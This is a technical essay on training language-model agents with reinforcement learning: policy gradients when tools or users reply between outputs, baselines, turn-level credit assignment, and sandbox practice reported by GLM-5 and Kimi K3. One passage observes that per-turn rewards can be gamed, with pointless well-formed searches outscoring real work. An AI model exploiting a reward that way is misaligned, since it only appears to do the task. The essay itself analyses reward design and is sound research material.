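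The Bayesian reading also supports an objection to treating RLHF as reinforcement learning at all. Maximising reward alone leads to a policy that writes only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. That is sensible for a robot choosing an action but not for a model that should produce varied text. One can also fit a policy to a target distribution without maximising a reward. For example, supervised fine-tuning on texts drawn from the target minimises KL(π* ‖ π). On this view, RLHF works because it matches a distribution, and describing it in terms of rewards is not essential. The view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, so a developer could use rejection sampling to inspect a few responses from π* and check that the target is right before training.

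The objection is weaker when one good response is enough. Someone who asks for a proof wants a correct one, and a model that always wrote the same correct proof would serve them well. If variety matters, the reward can include it. Projects that train with verifiers often set β to zero and still get large improvements, so closeness to a prior can't be the only reason such training works. When β is zero, every policy that always succeeds is equally good under the objective. The posterior for a very small β, which is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, is only one of these policies.

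Even where the Bayesian interpretation fits, it need not change the algorithm. The gradient of KL(π ‖ π*) is the RLHF policy gradient multiplied by −1/β, so minimising this divergence by sampling from the policy is REINFORCE with the KL penalty in the reward.

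## When tools or users respond between the model's outputs

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the searches, commands or purchases the model requests and adds the results to its text. In a conversation, a user's replies also add text. Because part of the text then comes from outside the model, the model's output is no longer a single action. The policy gradient still works, but its estimates get noisier, and the exact solution behind DPO and REBEL no longer applies.

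### Text that the model does not write

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to San José. Half of the users who ask this mean the city in California, half mean the capital of Costa Rica, and the prompt doesn't show which. The agent can book the flight to California straight away, for a reward of 1 if the user wanted that flight and 0 otherwise. Or it can ask which city the user means, read the answer and book the right flight, for a reward of 1 every time.

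Two of the four conditions for treating a response as one action can still hold, because the reward may arrive once at the end and the discount factor may be 1. But the text after the agent's clarifying question depends on the user, so the same question can lead to different results. Treating each turn (one output of the model and the reply to it) as a separate episode doesn't help, because the question influences the next prompt and receives no reward by itself.

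*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes RLHF as a degenerate MDP with one step, and agent training as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The definition in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a set of observations, and a distribution that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The policy never sees the state itself and acts on the history

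hₖ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, oₖ),

where the o's are observations and the a's are actions. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), the actions are messages to the user and tool calls, and the observations are the user's feedback and the tools' results. A verifier scores either the final state of the environment or the whole trajectory, which is the complete record of actions and observations. In the flight example, the hidden state is the destination, o₁ is the prompt, and o₂ is the user's answer.

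When a model writes a single response, facts hidden from it only add noise to its reward. If a tool or user replies between outputs, the model may learn such a fact in time to act on it.

A POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the whole history counts as the state, as Pernot and Retault note in *Drowning in Routine* (2026). In practice, agents don't always see the whole history. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, describes a search agent that loses accuracy when its context gets very long. Replacing all but the last five rounds of tool results with a short notice raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, from 55.3% to 62.0%. But the agent then can't distinguish histories that differ only in the deleted results.

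### What the policy gradient keeps

The probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = P(o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(o₃ | h₂, a₂) × …

For a single response, the factors for what happens between actions all equal 1. Here they can be anything, but they don't depend on the model's parameters θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms have a gradient of zero:

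∇log P(τ) = Σₖ ∇log π(aₖ | hₖ).

Multiplying this by the trajectory's reward gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, and we don't need to know how likely any reply was. Suppose the booking agent asks 20% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and it rises at a rate of 0.5 as the probability of asking rises. The log-probability of asking grows at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5, and that of guessing changes at a rate of −1/0.8 = −1.25, so the formula gives

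0.2 × 1 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (−1.25) = 0.5.

Group baselines also still work, because the average reward of other trajectories doesn't depend on the actions in this one. This requires each trajectory to have its own copy of the environment. If two trajectories shared a database and one deleted some records, its actions could change the other's reward and therefore its own baseline. Importance ratios can still be computed, because the environment's probabilities appear in the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving a product over the tokens the model wrote.

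The training software has to keep track of which tokens the model generated. A language model also assigns probabilities to the tool output it reads, so without this tracking the update would include that output. When the model samples a token, an advantage that doesn't depend on the choice of token contributes zero on average. Tokens from a tool don't follow the model's distribution, so their contribution need not average to zero, and the model would learn to predict the search results that appear in successful trajectories. If a query of 50 tokens returned a page of 5,000, most of the update could come from the page. The GLM-5 team therefore masks the tool output, so that only the model's tokens count towards the loss. The team also stores the exact tokens that the sampler produced, because converting the text back into tokens can shift their boundaries and attach advantages to the wrong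 ones.

### Luck that comes from outside

When a model writes a single response and a fixed program scores it, all the variation in reward comes from the policy's choices. When tools or users respond between outputs, the same choices can earn different rewards. The booking agent's reward averages 0.6 overall and 0.5 when it guesses the destination, so guessing has an advantage of −0.1. But each guess is weighted by either +0.4 or −0.6, depending on the user. The update reinforces half of the guesses, and only the average over many trajectories shows that guessing is a mistake.

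A baseline can remove some of this noise if it uses information the agent lacks when it acts. If the user wants California, both actions earn 1 and both advantages are zero. If the user wants Costa Rica, the policy earns 0.2 on average, so the advantage is −0.2 for guessing and +0.8 for asking. Averaged over the two destinations, the advantages are still −0.1 for guessing and +0.4 for asking, so the gradient remains unbiased. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the SWEET-RL algorithm introduced this idea to agent training as a privileged critic, which receives more information than the policy does.

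A group baseline can have the same effect without a critic. If the simulated user in every trajectory of a group wants to visit Costa Rica, the group's average reward estimates the expected reward for that destination. It therefore helps to start all trajectories in a group from the same hidden state, such as the same simulated user or the same faulty program.

An agent's trajectory can fail by chance, for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a crash in the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent runs its commands. The GLM-5 team records why each trajectory failed and discards those that ended because the environment crashed. If more than half of the trajectories in a group remain, the team repeats some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the group.

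Discarding a trajectory when the machine crashes is sensible if the crash is unrelated to what the agent did. If the agent's own commands caused the crash, discarding the trajectory also removes the penalty for those commands. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which summarises Moonshot AI's report on its Kimi K3 model, describes such a case. Aggressive agents caused kernel panics and deadlocks in container sandboxes, which share the host's operating system kernel, so K3's agents ran in virtual machines instead.

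### An optimum that no policy can reach

With a KL penalty, the best distribution over single responses is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). We can apply the same formula to the booking agent's trajectories, using β = 0.2 and a reference policy that asks 20% of the time.

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Reward | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks and books the right flight | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
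| Agent guesses, user wants California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Agent guesses, user wants Costa Rica | 0.4 | 0 | 0.004 |

In this distribution, more than 99% of guesses are right. No policy can achieve that, because half of the users want Costa Rica whatever the agent does. Copying only the agent's choices from the table gives a policy that asks 33% of the time, but the optimal policy asks 75% of the time. To find the optimal policy, we average the reward over the possible users before taking the exponential, which gives a weight of 0.2 × exp(1/0.2) = 29.7 to asking and 0.8 × exp(0.5/0.2) = 9.7 to guessing. Reweighting whole trajectories favours gambles because it raises the probability of lucky outcomes, which the agent can't control.

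For tasks with several turns, the same calculation starts at the last turn and works backwards, averaging over the possible replies from tools or users at each step. Unlike the formula for single responses, it needs a value for every history along the way.

DPO and REBEL also rely on a correspondence between differences in reward and differences in the policy's log-probabilities, which no longer holds. Suppose the agent writes the same guess after the same prompt in two trajectories, and is right in only one. The rewards differ by 1, but the log-probabilities are identical. One can still run either method on whole trajectories, but some of the differences it is meant to fit are due only to luck.

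### Routine turns and critical ones

If every turn in a trajectory gets the same advantage, a successful trajectory reinforces its useless tool calls along with the useful ones. *TRACE* (2026) makes this objection to group-relative advantages. *RTPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a trajectory's advantage is not a valid credit signal for a turn, because the advantage mixes that turn's effect with earlier states and later randomness, and because the baseline comes from trajectories in other states.

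This describes individual samples correctly, but the gradient for each turn is still right on average, as it is for tokens that share one advantage. The gradient is noisier, and Pernot and Retault calculate by how much.

When a coding agent tries to repair a program, its decision about whether the bug is in the parser or the optimiser largely determines the outcome, but it makes little difference whether it then runs the full test suite or only the failing test. Pernot and Retault call a turn routine if the distribution of the final reward is the same for every action the policy might take there, and critical otherwise. The decision density ρ is the average number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

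Routine turns resemble the unimportant tokens in a long response: with a shared advantage they add only noise, which a perfect critic would remove. If we add routine turns to a task while keeping the critical ones fixed, the perfect critic's signal-to-noise ratio, the average gradient divided by the standard deviation, is higher than that of the trajectory-level estimate by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. With an imperfect critic, the factor is proportional to

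1/√(ρ + σ²),

where σ² is the variance that the critic's errors add to the gradient per turn. If one turn in 50 is critical, and we ignore the constants, the factor is 7.1 for a perfect critic, 5 for σ² = 0.02 and only 1.4 for σ² = 0.5. The formula assumes that the errors average out in the gradient, so it doesn't cover a critic with systematic errors.

Pernot and Retault tested the theory in two experiments on an artificial task called Diluted Doors, with a small transformer as the policy. The policy moves through a tree and gets its reward at the end. In a critical state, only one door is correct. Between critical states, it passes through a chosen number of routine states where all paths are equivalent.

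The first experiment measured the signal-to-noise ratio before training, using exact values for the turn-level estimate. In the second, the policy was trained until its average reward reached 0.9, and the value of each visited state was estimated by sampling continuations from that state.

| | Every turn critical | One turn in 51 critical |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio, turn-level ÷ trajectory-level | 2.3 | 17.4 |
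| Training steps needed, trajectory-level ÷ turn-level | 1.02 | 2.14 |

The first row follows the predicted law closely. In the second row, turn-level credit saved no training steps when every turn was critical. When few turns were critical, it only halved the number of steps, even though its gradient had 17 times the signal-to-noise ratio. The sampled continuations also took extra computation that the step count leaves out, so turn-level credit may not have reduced the total computation.

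*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) expresses the common view that assigning credit gets harder as interactions get longer. Pernot and Retault's analysis suggests that length matters mainly because long tasks tend to contain more routine turns. If most turns of a long task are critical, a critic is unlikely to be worth using. But they ran no experiments on language-model agents and report that nobody has measured decision density in them, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. They propose estimating decision density by trying alternative actions at the same turn and checking whether the final reward changes.

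### Giving credit to single turns

One way to assign credit by turn is to treat each turn as one action of an MDP. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes an algorithm that does this, Turn-PPO, in which a complete response and the feedback to it form one large action. Part of the bandit description still applies within a turn, where the history is the context, the response is the action, and the expected final reward after the response serves as the score.

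ArCHer (2024) combined a critic for whole turns with a policy gradient for the tokens inside them. *VETTA* (2026) trains a critic with two outputs, one estimating the values of turns and the other the values of tokens. It combines the resulting advantages by centring the token advantages within each response. Because they then average to zero, they can shift credit between tokens without changing the response's total credit.

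Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) computes advantages for single turns without a critic. It finds states that several trajectories in a group share and compares what happened after each visit. Suppose an agent attempts a shopping task eight times. Five attempts reach the right product's page, and four of these succeed, while the fifth picks the wrong size. The other three never find the page and fail. The table shows the weights for the choice of size under two baselines, the average reward of all other attempts and the average reward of the other attempts that reached the page.

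| | Baseline from all other attempts | Baseline from the same page |
|---|---|---|
| Right size | +0.57 | +0.25 |
| Wrong size | −0.57 | −1 |

The second baseline takes into account that an attempt which has reached the page will probably succeed. Picking the wrong size therefore gets a larger penalty, and picking the right one gets less credit. (GiGPO's own advantages differ in detail, and it adds them to the usual advantage for the whole trajectory.)

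GiGPO depends on states that recur. Two trajectories rarely share their entire history, so the software has to treat them as being in the same state when, for example, they reach the same web page. If a difference in their histories matters later, the average reward from that page becomes a poorer baseline, but it doesn't bias the gradient as long as it comes from other trajectories. The bigger problem is that matches can be hard to find because, as *RTPO* points out, trajectories for the same task often diverge into different situations. GiGPO should therefore suit an online shop with a limited number of pages better than free-form programming, where two agents will seldom have edited the files in exactly the same way.

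Comparisons at shared states still rely on final success. A good move followed by a blunder, for instance, looks bad until enough other trajectories have passed through the same state. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) identifies problems with relying on final success in both successful and failed trajectories, and proposes assigning credit on a graph of the states that trajectories share.

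Rewards for single turns provide information that the final reward lacks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes two examples. ARTIST checks each tool call and rewards it immediately, and MT-GRPO credits early turns both for their own quality, such as how useful a search was, and for the final outcome. Another algorithm, TARL, uses a language model to judge every turn.

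Like process rewards for mathematics, these rewards can change what the agent is trained to do. If a well-formed search earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, ten well-formed but pointless searches earn as much as a correct answer. SPA-RL avoids part of this problem by dividing the final reward among the steps instead of adding new rewards.

### Returning to an earlier turn

Turn values can also be estimated from sampled continuations, as in Pernot and Retault's second experiment. For a single response, this only requires feeding the partial text back to the model. For an agent, the environment must also be restored to its earlier state, because the agent may have changed files, started programs or filled a shopping basket.

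Sandboxes can make this fast. According to codepointer, the system behind Kimi K3 saves a virtual machine in 133 milliseconds, resumes it in 49, and can start several copies from one saved state. Training and evaluation used about 51 million sandboxes. Moonshot reports using these functions to pause the machines of unfinished trajectories, restore them after failures, and copy a finished sandbox so that scoring can't alter the original, but they would also let an agent try several continuations from any turn.

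The model's text generation can take about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime, so generating the continuations would probably take far longer than copying the machine. A simulated user is a program that can answer the same question again, but some environments can't be copied at all. A real customer can't forget the earlier conversation, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### What laboratories report

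Despite the many proposals for turn-level credit, laboratories report using methods close to those for single responses. The GLM-5 team samples several trajectories for each problem and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, although it does when training the model on reasoning problems. The objective printed for agent training leaves out the log-probabilities, so it would always equal zero, but a later formula in the report includes them. The tasks include more than 10,000 software engineering environments built from real bug reports and feature requests.

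Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* page describes a similar approach for an earlier agent, which gets rewards for correct solutions and learns from the full trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* finds that many research agents learn only from a final reward, a method it calls simple and robust but slow to credit important early steps.

Long trajectories also worsen the problem of outdated samples, because the sampler may get new weights several times before an agent finishes. The GLM-5 team computes the ratio between each token's probability under the current policy and the probability recorded during sampling, and ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule applies on both sides of the range whatever the sign of the advantage. The team also discards trajectories whose oldest part comes from a policy that is too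 old. For Kimi K3, Moonshot pauses generation once a certain share of the trajectories is complete and resumes the unfinished ones in the next iteration.

Both laboratories do use token-level credit in a later stage, but it comes from other models instead of a critic. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to combine their abilities. This final model writes its own trajectories, and each token earns a reward based on how much more or less likely the matching version finds it. The GLM-5 team uses earlier checkpoints of its model in the same way, with the advantage

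Âₜ = log(π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) / π(yₜ | sₜ)).

Each token now has its own advantage, so the team samples only one trajectory per prompt instead of several. This method can't replace the earlier training because it needs a teacher that already performs the task well.
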